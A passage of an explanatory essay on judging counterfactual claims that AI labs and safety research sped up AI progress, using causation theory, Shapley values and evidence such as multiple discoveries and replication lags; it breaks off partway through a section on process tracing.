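# Evaluating counterfactual impact claims about AI labs and safety research

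## The disputed claims and the history behind them

A counterfactual impact claim compares what happened with what would have happened if some person, company or piece of research had not existed. People have disputed such claims about artificial intelligence (AI) for years. People who feared that advanced AI could end in catastrophe helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that now lead its development. Safety researchers also developed training and analysis methods that AI companies now use. Critics say these efforts sped up the race to build advanced AI. Defenders answer that most of the progress would have happened anyway, or that the benefits outweigh any loss of time to prepare.

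### How a language model is built

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. It is built on a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts the next word or fragment of a word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. An algorithm compares each prediction with the real text and corrects the numbers slightly, and the process repeats until the predictions are good. The resulting model holds a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. If someone types in a question, the model may produce more questions instead of an answer, because questions on the internet often come in lists.

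Developers then train the model further so that it behaves like an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good responses, often written by people for this purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences and use its predictions to score the language model's responses. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce the kinds of responses that tend to score well.

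In practice, supervised fine-tuning needs someone who can produce a good answer, while RLHF needs only someone who can recognise one. This is a large part of why safety researchers became interested in RLHF. They expected people to want AI systems to do things that nobody could demonstrate or write down as a rule, but that people might still be able to evaluate.

Interpretability is research into how a neural network computes its outputs. Nobody chooses the billions of numbers in a network by hand, so even its developers cannot directly see why it gave a certain answer. Interpretability researchers look for the parts of the network that respond to a given concept or carry out a given step. Their usual safety motive is to detect problems in a model's inner workings that its outputs don't show. But understanding why a model works may also help an engineer build a better one, a side effect that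 safety researchers call a capability externality.

### The three companies

Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, Hassabis (2019) recalled a tiny company in "a very unfashionable area" whose mission was to understand and recreate intelligence. Its early investors already overlapped with the safety movement. They included Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, and *Timeline of AI safety* lists Thiel and Tallinn as key funders of the first organisations devoted to the dangers of AI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

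OpenAI followed in December 2015, as a non-profit with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. Its founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) acknowledged that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, and argued that the world would then need "a leading research institution which can prioritize a good outcome for all". This is a counterfactual argument, since it assumes that without OpenAI somebody less suitable would lead. The founders' private emails are more explicit about who that was. Safety was also part of the pitch. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the text the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, with the wording that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". OpenAI's own page now reads "as possible". An early mission page, from when OpenAI had 60 full-time staff, gives the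 aim as building "safe AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. The page survives in the files of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, which granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

OpenAI's GPT language models began to draw wide attention in 2019, when the company announced GPT-2 but at first withheld the full version. GPT-3 followed in 2020. Dario Amodei, who had co-led the work on both, then left with his sister Daniela and five colleagues, and the seven founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who said the group thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also said that Amodei and Altman did not get along.

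In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational version of a model from the GPT-3.5 series. *Timeline of AI safety* describes the release as triggering an "arms race" among OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, to speed up its response.

As of December 2026, frontier AI models, the most capable in existence, belong largely to these three companies. Google's Gemini had more than 950 million monthly users by August. That month, Hassabis became Google DeepMind's chair and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running it, according to the Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Anthropic went public in November, raising $81.3 billion, a record according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for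 the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the company ended its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion. More than 100 protesters stood outside its San Francisco headquarters that day. By the end of the month, its market value had slipped closer to $1 trillion. OpenAI competes with both companies for customers, staff and computing hardware.

### What critics assert and who disagrees

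The broadest disputed claim is that founding safety-focused labs intensified racing, in which developers move faster or take less care because they fear a rival will get ahead. A short post on the forum LessWrong, *Is there an analysis of the common consideration*, gives the basic argument, using the case of one lab splitting into two. People who used to cooperate now compete, so they hurry towards powerful AI and neglect their own safety work, while safety research elsewhere gets no corresponding boost. The post takes no side, and its author could think of arguments both ways.

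*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents an economic model of a similar idea. In the model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and be more dangerous. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value.

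The model's assumption of a fixed pool fits Anthropic badly. Its founders did take their skills out of OpenAI, but the company has also raised $141 billion, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), and it is unclear how much of that money would otherwise have gone into AI. In the model, new money also makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can either raise or lower the risk of catastrophe.

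The accusation about racing comes mostly from people in the safety movement itself, some of them from inside the companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Zarkesh (2026) reached a milder version of this verdict in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, after leaving Anthropic. Others blame the whole enterprise on Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was warning about AI long before these companies existed, or on effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time.

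The labs' leaders, many of their staff and some of the people who funded them take the other side. Amodei repeated the best-known defence in October 2026, in a reply to the safety advocate Nathan Calvin that *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted. He calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a company that builds AI responsibly raises the bar for the whole industry. He wrote that the forces behind it are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". Someone could accept this whole argument and still think that Anthropic brought powerful AI closer by a year.

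A narrower claim is that RLHF, a technique from safety research, made AI commercially viable sooner by removing an obstacle to selling language models. Critics within the safety movement argue that ChatGPT differed from its unprofitable predecessors mainly in its use of RLHF. Several of the researchers who developed the method disagree, arguing that supervised fine-tuning would have worked nearly as well, that ChatGPT owed more to its simple chat window and open access, and that someone would have tried RLHF before long anyway. Both sides can cite InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback before ChatGPT.

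The last claim is that interpretability findings helped engineers build better models. It worries a smaller group, mainly safety researchers who would like some results to stay private. Some firms that sell interpretability tools make much the same claim to advertise their products. The sceptics include interpretability researchers who think their field has so far given model builders little they could use, and engineers who improve models by trial and error and feel no need for the theory.

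### Contribution, counterfactual difference and net effect

These arguments often go wrong because people treat three questions as one: whether the lab or method contributed to faster progress, whether progress would have been slower without it, and whether the world was worse off as a result. Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next.

Suppose two teams are working on the same component. One finishes in March, and everybody adopts its version. The other would have finished in May. The March team contributed the entire component used in the product, but its acceleration, the time by which a given level of capability arrives earlier than it otherwise would have, is only two months. Papers, job titles and product histories can usually establish contribution. Acceleration is harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the March team, which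 nobody observed.

A contribution can also look trivial and make a great difference. Someone who introduces a founder to an investor adds nothing to the technology, but the company would not exist without that introduction if no other investor would have funded it. This is why critics examine who met whom around 2010, and why a list of technical achievements does not address their argument.

Whether the two months did harm depends on what people would have done with the extra time, and on everything else that the March team changed. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* makes this point against people who blame the safety movement for the AI race. It accepts that DeepMind, OpenAI and the early safety focus of the leading firms accelerated progress, "but that's not all they did". It argues that people who imagine history without them tend to assume that developers would have cared about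 safety anyway. The essay imagines a world in which Yudkowsky never talked to Hassabis, Altman or the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and acknowledges the danger of reasoning from a fiction. The objection is still fair, because AI might come later in such a world but with fewer people prepared for it.

A lab that had no effect on when powerful AI arrived might still have affected, for better or worse, which company was ahead at that point or what regulators knew.

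Keeping the questions apart also reveals inconsistent reasoning about credit and blame. A common defence of RLHF is that its invention was overdetermined, meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. If so, its safety benefits would also mostly have come anyway, and its inventors can claim little credit for them beyond an earlier date. Likewise, critics who say that rivals would have adopted Anthropic's safety practices without Anthropic, but would never have matched its pace, need to argue for treating the two differently. There may well be a reason to do so, since commercial pressure rewards speed more reliably than care.

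### Decisions that depend on the answers

Some people face these questions when choosing a job. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon publicly resigned after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Fortune, 2026). The effect of accepting an offer from such a company differs from the effect of the whole company, and depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing. Anthropic employs more than 5,000 people and could probably hire the next candidate on the list, but its seven founders were presumably much harder to replace. Leaving also has effects. Huamani credits Coxon's message with starting conversations across the industry, and Amodei responded to it with an essay calling for an industry-wide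 slowdown.

Funders have a similar problem. When Open Philanthropy made its $30 million grant, OpenAI already had $1 billion in pledges, although it had expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in its first few years. Whether the grant sped up AI depends on how short of money OpenAI was. When choosing research grants, a funder who believes that RLHF brought profitable AI forward by a year has reason to avoid projects that would make models easier to sell, whereas one who thinks it was only a few days can mostly ignore the issue. Far more money may soon depend on such judgements, because Anthropic's founders have said that they will give away 80% of their shares.

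Researchers must also decide what to publish. OpenAI began by promising to share its papers and code publicly, but within four years it was withholding GPT-2. An interpretability team with a finding that might improve models has to guess how soon others would reach it. If others would reach it within a month, secrecy delays the capability by a month at most and keeps the finding from other safety researchers for just as long.

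The companies now make the same kind of guess about slowing down. At the share sale, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of AI systems for as long as safety required. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing for investors and concluded that the company will not do most of this unless the rest of the industry joins in. That condition reflects a judgement that if one lab holds back, its rivals will soon build what it did not. The judgement matters more as development speeds up. Huamani reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. At that rate, a lab that pauses for one month gives up about as much progress as it would have in a two-month pause in 2025.

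## What a counterfactual claim has to specify

A lab considering a pause compares two possible futures. The claim that Anthropic sped up AI is the same kind of comparison about the past, between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can check that claim until it specifies an action, a baseline, an outcome with a unit, and a date from which to judge.

The claim "Anthropic sped up AI" specifies almost none of this. A testable version would be: "By founding Anthropic in 2021 instead of staying at OpenAI, seven people caused the first model that could do a day's programming unaided to arrive eight weeks earlier, judging by the evidence available in 2026." (The eight weeks are invented.) The action is the easiest part to specify, though people still switch from one action to another. Founding a company, releasing a particular model and hiring a particular engineer have different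 effects, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

### Choosing the baseline

The counterfactual baseline is the specific alternative history compared with the actual one. Suppose a training method takes 1,200 researcher-months of work. A new lab puts 100 people on it and finishes in 12 months. Its only rival has 50 people working separately on the same problem and would need 24 months.

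If the baseline is that the new lab's people do no AI research, the lab brought the method forward by 12 months. But the same 100 people might otherwise have joined the rival. The combined team of 150 would have finished in 8 months, so in that case founding the lab delayed the method by 4 months. If half of them had joined the rival and the other half had left the field, the method would have arrived at the same time as it did.

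Real research doesn't add up this neatly. People on large teams slow each other down, and a new company may raise money that its founders could never have attracted as employees. Still, two people could agree about everything the lab did and disagree about whether it sped up or slowed down progress, because they are assuming different baselines without stating them.

The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer holds that causal claims always involve a contrast of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates the idea with Suzy, who steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. The claim that the theft made her ill is true if the speaker is comparing the theft with leaving the shop empty-handed, but false if the speaker is comparing it with paying for the cake.

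David Lewis proposed the best-known counterfactual theory of causation in 1973. To construct the alternative history, he kept the past as it was until just before the event, removed the event with as small a change as possible, and let the world run on from there. People who argue about labs often break this rule, either by changing the earlier past or by not following the consequences forward. A critic makes the first mistake by simply assuming that, without Anthropic, its founders would have stayed at OpenAI and worked contentedly. The alternative history should still contain their distrust of OpenAI's leaders.

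Others remove the lab but assume that everything afterwards, including what its competitors did, would have happened exactly as it did in reality. In the example above, the rival might well have hired more people without the leading lab, which would make 12 months too high an estimate. The estimate would be too low if the rival was hurrying only because the lab was ahead, which is also possible.

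### The outcome and the date of judgement

In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. Intuitively, the rain caused the delay but not the fire. The argument about AI labs is also mostly about timing, since hardly anyone thinks powerful AI will exist only because of a single company. So the natural outcome to compare is the date when AI reaches a stated milestone, with the difference measured in weeks or months. The milestone has to be explicit, because a lab could bring a popular product forward by a year but the underlying capability by only a week.

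The last thing to specify is the date from which impact is judged. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a post about how charities count their impact, gives the example of the AstraZeneca, Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna COVID vaccines, all authorised by Western regulators in December 2020. In hindsight, each seems to have made little difference because the other two were available. Beforehand, nobody knew which would work. If each team had an independent 50% chance of success, each had a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. Since a vaccine was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, that chance could justify funding a project that turned out to be redundant.

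Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, draw the distinction formally. Responsibility, in their sense, depends on all the facts, including those that came out later. Blame is the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they knew or ought to have known before acting. In one example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle, nobody knows which, holds live bullets. The marksman with that rifle has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. Likewise, blaming OpenAI's founders for starting a race requires evidence about what they could have foreseen in 2015, whereas an estimate of how many months were lost to the race can use everything that has come to light since.

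### The but-for test and where it fails

The standard way to compare the two histories is a test from law, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Lewis made this exact using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. "If A had not happened, B would not have happened" is true when some world with neither A nor B is more like ours than any world with B but not A.

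The but-for test fails when an event is overdetermined. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* describes two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest, where either match alone would burn the whole forest. If either arsonist were absent, the other's match would still burn it down, so by the but-for test neither of them caused the fire.

The test also fails under preemption, where one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. Suppose two assassins take aim at a dictator, and one lowers his gun on seeing the other fire. The dictator would have died either way. Lewis handled this case by tracing a chain of dependence. The bullet's flight depends on the shot, and the death depends on the bullet's flight because the second assassin has given up by then. There is no such chain when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives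 first and shatters it. Billy's rock is already in the air, so the shattering does not depend on Suzy's rock at any stage. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) points out that both patterns defeat the test because removing any single candidate cause leaves the outcome unchanged.

Halpern and Pearl's remedy is to run the test under a suitable contingency. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. If we hold fixed the fact that Suzy's rock did hit and remove Billy's throw, the bottle still breaks, so his throw was not a cause. In the arsonist case, the contingency has to be contrary to fact. If the second match had never fallen, the fire would have depended on the first. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives the general form, in which A is a cause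 of B if, conditional on some appropriate further fact, A is a but-for cause of B. Most of the technical work is in defining "appropriate", because the contingency must not interfere with the process by which the cause actually operated.

On this account, when two research teams pursue the same method and one develops it first, the winner's work caused the method to exist and the loser's did not, as most people would expect. This doesn't establish how much difference the winner made. The result also depends on how the situation is modelled, as Halpern and Pearl stress, and someone has to choose which events to include. They regard this as an advantage because it focuses debate on which model describes the world better.

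Claims about acceleration can avoid much of the problem more simply, by treating the timing of an event as the outcome. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have shattered a moment later, so the exact time it shattered depends on her. Lewis was unwilling to define causation this way. A poison may kill more slowly on a full stomach, and dinner would then count as a cause of the victim's death. But someone who asks how much earlier a capability arrived is asking only about timing, and can accept that dinner delayed the death. The team that finished its component in March, ahead of a rival due in May, fails the but-for test if the outcome is "the component exists by June" and passes it if the outcome is the date of completion.

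### Dividing the credit between two labs

Suppose now that dates don't matter, and that a method is worth 1 to the world if it exists and 0 if it doesn't. If either of two labs would have found it alone, removing one lab changes nothing, so each has a but-for effect of 0. If the method needed both labs, perhaps because one supplied the data and the other the algorithm, then without either one the method wouldn't exist. Each lab then has a but-for effect of 1, and the two effects sum to 2.

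The arithmetic in both sums is correct. Removing the first lab and removing the second are different alternative histories, so their effects need not add up to the effect of removing both. Adding them anyway is a mistake, for instance when someone totals the impact that several organisations have each claimed for the same success.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation, produces shares that do add up. Imagine that the participants arrive one at a time in random order. Note how much each adds to the total on arrival, and average that over every possible order. For participant i among n participants, the formula is

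φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, |S| is the number of members in the group, and v is the value that a group can produce by itself. The factorials give the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Two labs can arrive in only two orders, so each order has a weight of 1/2. If either lab alone is enough, a lab adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, for an average of 1/2. If both are necessary, it adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so the average is again 1/2.

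Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, a third measure, equals 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the participant. A voter on the winning side of an 11–0 election has a degree of 1/6, because five other votes would have to switch first. In a 6–5 election, a winning voter's degree is 1.

| Measure | Either lab is enough | Both labs are necessary |
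|---|---|---|
| But-for effect of each lab | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the but-for effects | 0 | 2 |
| Degree of responsibility of each lab | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each lab | 1/2 | 1/2 |

### The case for Shapley values and the reply

In *Shapley values* (2019), Nuño Sempere argued that people who want to do good should maximise their Shapley value instead of their but-for effect. In his main example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10. Each has a but-for effect of 15 in the joint project, which is more than 10, so both choose it and the world gets 15 units when it could have had 20. Their Shapley values in the joint project are only 7.5 each, so if they maximise Shapley value, both choose the separate projects.

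Sempere also points out that the Shapley value is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, equivalent participants get equal shares, the order of arrival makes no difference, and someone who never adds anything gets nothing. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) derives the same formula from similar axioms for dividing a group's blame among its members.

One of Sempere's cases resembles the dispute about AI. Ten people can each replicate GPT-2 and release it freely, and all ten do so. One release is enough to cause the full harm of 10 million units. Each person has a but-for effect of zero, since the other nine would have released it anyway, while the Shapley value assigns each of them 1 million units of harm.

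The reply is that someone making a decision needs to know the marginal difference, meaning how the world will differ if they act. The philosopher Derek Parfit had already argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) against a simpler rule that credits everyone involved with an equal share of the result. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Four people are ready to do this. You could join them as a fifth, or save ten other people elsewhere by yourself. The equal-share rule favors joining, because your share as one of five rescuers would be twenty lives, but the miners would be saved without you and the ten other people would die.

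In another version, the rescue needs you and exactly three others, and you could instead save fifty people alone. Your share of the rescue is twenty-five, so under the rule you would save the fifty, and fifty more people would die than if you had joined the rescue. Because the rescuers are interchangeable, the Shapley value gives the same shares of twenty and twenty-five and leads to the same wrong choices. Comparing but-for effects leads to the right choice in both versions. Joining the rescue saves 0 additional people in the earlier version, against 10 for the alternative, and 100 in this one, against 50.

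Defenders of the Shapley value can answer that Parfit's other rescuers have already made up their minds. Their choices are fixed, and when only one decision is still open, the Shapley value equals the but-for effect. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* argues that large funders are rarely in that position, because other funders watch what they do and adjust. This is a fair point about charities and probably about AI labs too, but it is a reason to predict those reactions well, which a but-for estimate should do anyway. Where people like Alice and Bob can talk to each other, they can also look for the best joint plan directly, which would help them more than a formula.

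A more basic limitation, shown in the table, is that each lab's Shapley value is 1/2 whether or not the other lab would produce the method without it. A regulator considering whether to close one lab therefore can't use the value to predict whether the other would still produce the method. Shapley values are better suited to dividing credit afterwards, but even then the result depends on who counts as a participant. In Sempere's example of a vaccination campaign, a charity's reminders get credit for 250,000 vaccinations when the government counts as one participant. If the government is instead counted as ten indispensable agencies, the charity's credit for the same campaign falls to about 45,000. Anyone computing OpenAI's Shapley value would have to decide whether its investors and chip suppliers were separate participants.

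Parfit says that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if the act makes no difference by itself. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him, neither person made a difference, but both acted wrongly. Similarly, three labs might each say truthfully that the other two would have built the same systems, but the three together could still have brought those systems forward by years. A claim about their combined effect needs a separate baseline, a history without any of the three labs.

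It also needs a limit, because otherwise bystanders would become guilty just by being added to a guilty group. Parfit counts only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. In his murder example, this rule excludes the dancer Fred Astaire, a bystander. By this standard, a critic who holds "the safety movement" responsible for the AI race has to show which parts of the movement made the difference.

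### When an early discovery moves later milestones

Finding a method sooner does not necessarily make all later advances come sooner. Suppose developers' other work raises capability by r points a month on some scale, and the method adds a one-off gain of G points. The method arrives at time t1 in the actual history and at a later time, t2, under the baseline.

The actual and baseline histories are the same until t1. Between t1 and t2, the actual history is ahead by G points. At t2 the baseline gains the same G points and catches up, so a milestone that both histories pass after t2 arrives on the same day in both.

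If the actual history reaches a milestone between t1 and t2, the baseline reaches it later. This shift is at most G/r months, the time ordinary growth takes to cover G points. It is also at most t2 − t1 months, because the actual history gains none of the G points before t1 and the baseline has all of them by t2. To calculate the exact shift, let T be the time at which ordinary growth alone would have reached the milestone. The actual history reaches it at T − G/r or t1, whichever is later, and the baseline reaches it at T or t2, whichever is earlier. The shift is the time between these two dates.

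Suppose a score starts at zero and grows by 2 points a month, and a new method adds 6 points. The lab finds the method in month 10, and its rival would have found it in month 15. The method is worth G/r = 3 months of growth, which is less than the t2 − t1 = 5 months between the two discovery dates, so the lab's discovery can move any milestone by at most 3 months.

| Milestone | Actual history | Baseline | Shift |
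|---|---|---|---|
| 18 points | month 9 | month 9 | none |
| 24 points | month 10 | month 12 | 2 months |
| 28 points | month 11 | month 14 | 3 months |
| 34 points | month 14 | month 15 | 1 month |
| 40 points | month 17 | month 17 | none |

The lab beat its rival by five months, but this lead did not change when 36 points or any higher level was reached. Had the rival been only one month behind, no date would have moved by more than a month. Critics who subtract a discovery's lead time from the date of a distant milestone, such as human-level AI, are not checking whether the lead still makes a difference by then.

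An early discovery causes a lasting shift only if it sets off a further effect that the baseline never makes up. Extra investment is the obvious candidate, so it matters a lot whether ChatGPT brought new money into AI. For example, the early method might attract investors and raise growth from 2 points a month to 2.4 during the five months before the rival would have caught up, which adds 2 points. If growth is then 2 in both histories, the actual one stays 2 points ahead and reaches every later milestone a month early. If growth stays at 2.4 in the actual history and 2 in the baseline, the lead keeps widening, and a milestone at 60 points arrives nearly three months early.

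However, the investment needs its own baseline, because the rival's discovery in month 15 might have excited investors just as much. Growth would then be 2.4 in both histories from that month on, and the lasting shift would shrink to about 25 days. Knock-on effects can also work in the opposite direction, for example if an alarming early product leads governments to restrict the next one. Where AI systems do part of the research, the temporary lead can also have a knock-on effect, because for those five months the developers have a better model to help them build its successor.

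## How to find out what would have happened otherwise

Calculations like these depend on the date when somebody else would have found the method, which nobody observed. In the worked example, that date was month 15 by assumption. For real labs, people have to estimate it with tools that sociologists, economists, political scientists and historians developed for other purposes.

### Independent discovery

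If two groups make the same discovery independently, the second would have made it even without the first. The gap between their dates therefore estimates how much earlier the discovery came because of the first group. This method requires evidence that neither group learned from the other.

*Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), by the sociologist Robert Merton, is the classic study of such cases. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 discoveries that more than one scientist had made, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Merton thought that these multiples were the normal pattern in science, and that many apparent exceptions would have become multiples too, but scientists usually drop a problem when they hear that someone else has solved it.

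An individual scientist can matter even if someone else would eventually have made the same discovery, because it might have come a decade later. Only about a fifth of the multiple discoveries Merton studied fell within a single year, and in about a third the discoveries were ten or more years apart.

Multiples don't prove that a discovery was inevitable either. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined discoveries as a thousand ripe apples and researchers as a thousand blindfolded pickers, each reaching for one apple at random. The chance that exactly k pickers reach for a given apple is about e⁻¹/k!. So about 184 apples get two pickers and 61 get three, close to Merton's counts of 179 and 51, but 368 get none. If one picker drops out, there is a 37% chance that nobody else reaches for that picker's apple.

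In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a striking case of multiple discovery. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a certain kind of logical formula can take values that make the formula true. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, it held that for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables.

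OpenAI announced its refutation of the hypothesis on 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), is dated 27 October, but it reports that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, so the model can't have learned from OpenAI's announcement. If OpenAI's model had not refuted the hypothesis, it would very probably have been refuted at about the same time anyway. The publication dates alone would be weaker evidence, because Anthropic knew of OpenAI's result by the time it published and may have hurried.

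Few multiple discoveries are clearer than this one, but it supports only a narrow claim about what would have happened if OpenAI's model had failed on one problem in one month. The claim doesn't cover what would have happened if OpenAI had not been founded in 2015, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. The two models may also have taken similar routes, since both algorithms count a formula's solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists.

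In July 2026 two teams posted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography three hours and eighteen minutes apart. According to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, the teams had worked separately after the same talk, and both credited the same AI model with the central idea. Scientific American identified the model as OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Without either one of the teams, the result would have been delayed by a few hours at most. But the two papers can't show whether the model was replaceable, because without it both teams might have failed to find a proof.

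Outsiders often can't tell whether two efforts were independent. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down. The company said it began work on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had tackled the proof after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related problem. Scientific American reported that OpenAI denied the allegations. While that dispute is open, nobody can use the dates to estimate how long either side would have taken without the other.

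### Replication lag

More often the second group plainly knows about the first. The replication lag is the time a rival takes to match a result after the leader releases it. It is popular because it needs only release dates and a standard for what counts as a match.

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and it released the full o1 on 5 December. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November and the finished version, DeepSeek-R1, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, and that the full o1 scored 79.2%.

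| OpenAI release | DeepSeek release | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| o1 preview | R1 preview | 69 days |
| o1 preview | R1 | 130 days |
| Full o1 | R1 | 46 days |

The answer varies by a factor of nearly three depending on which pair is compared. The 130-day figure is the time from the first sign of the technique to a polished product, so one of the other two figures is better for estimating when a given level of ability became available.

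None of the three is an estimate of how far OpenAI brought reasoning models forward, because DeepSeek could learn from o1. OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning but revealed that the approach worked, and that results improved with more reinforcement learning and more time spent thinking. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples.

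The lead OpenAI would have had over DeepSeek working without knowledge of o1 is the observed lag plus the time DeepSeek saved by knowing about o1. If the observed lag is 69 days and DeepSeek saved six months, that lead is over eight months. Nobody knows how much time DeepSeek saved, but it had published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1, which suggests that it was already working on a similar approach.

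DeepSeek may also be the wrong rival to use, because the baseline is the date when the first rival would have achieved the same result. Google researchers published work in August 2024 on letting models use more computation for each answer, and Google released an experimental reasoning model on 19 December, a month before R1.

The observed lag can also be far longer than the real one, because a rival that was a month from finishing may abandon its project once the leader has published, as Merton's scientists did.

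Just knowing that an answer exists can save a follower a lot of work. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture, open since 1946, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Anthropic employees then reported that their company's Claude Mythos could solve the problem too, often by another route, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*. One of them called this a sign of "serious overhang", meaning existing capability that nobody had used. But the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that people had probably made limited progress because they believed the conjecture was true. Anyone who set a model to work on it after 20 May knew it was false. The short lag is therefore good evidence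 that Mythos could find a proof, but poor evidence that Anthropic would have asked it to look for one that spring without OpenAI's announcement. The same caution applies to lags between GPT-3 and its successors, or between Claude and its rivals.

### Process tracing

Suppose someone claims that lab A's release made lab B bring its own launch forward from June to March. Dates can show that lab B moved after lab A, but not why. Process tracing means looking within a single case for evidence of each step between the supposed cause and its effect. In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera classified such evidence by how much finding it strengthens a claim and how much failing to find it weakens the claim.

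A hoop test is a condition that must hold if the claim is true. Here, B's managers must have known about or expected A's release when they changed the date. If they changed it on 1 February and A's release surprised everyone on 10 February, the claim is false. Passing the test supports the claim only a little, because people in the industry hear about each other's releases.

A smoking gun would be an email from B's chief executive telling staff, "A has shipped, so we launch in March and skip the last round of testing." Such an email would nearly settle whether A's release affected B's launch decision. Not finding one would be only weak evidence against an effect, because people also make such decisions in conversation.

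Evidence is doubly decisive if one result would confirm the claim and another would refute it. Suppose B made its managers log the reason for every change of date on the day they made it, and an auditor checked the log. The log would confirm the claim if the recorded reason was A's release, and refute it if the reason was an early delivery of chips. Outsiders almost never see a record this complete.

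Bayes' rule quantifies the differences. The odds on the claim after seeing the evidence equal the prior odds times the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The table starts from a 50% probability that the claim is true and uses invented probabilities for the evidence.

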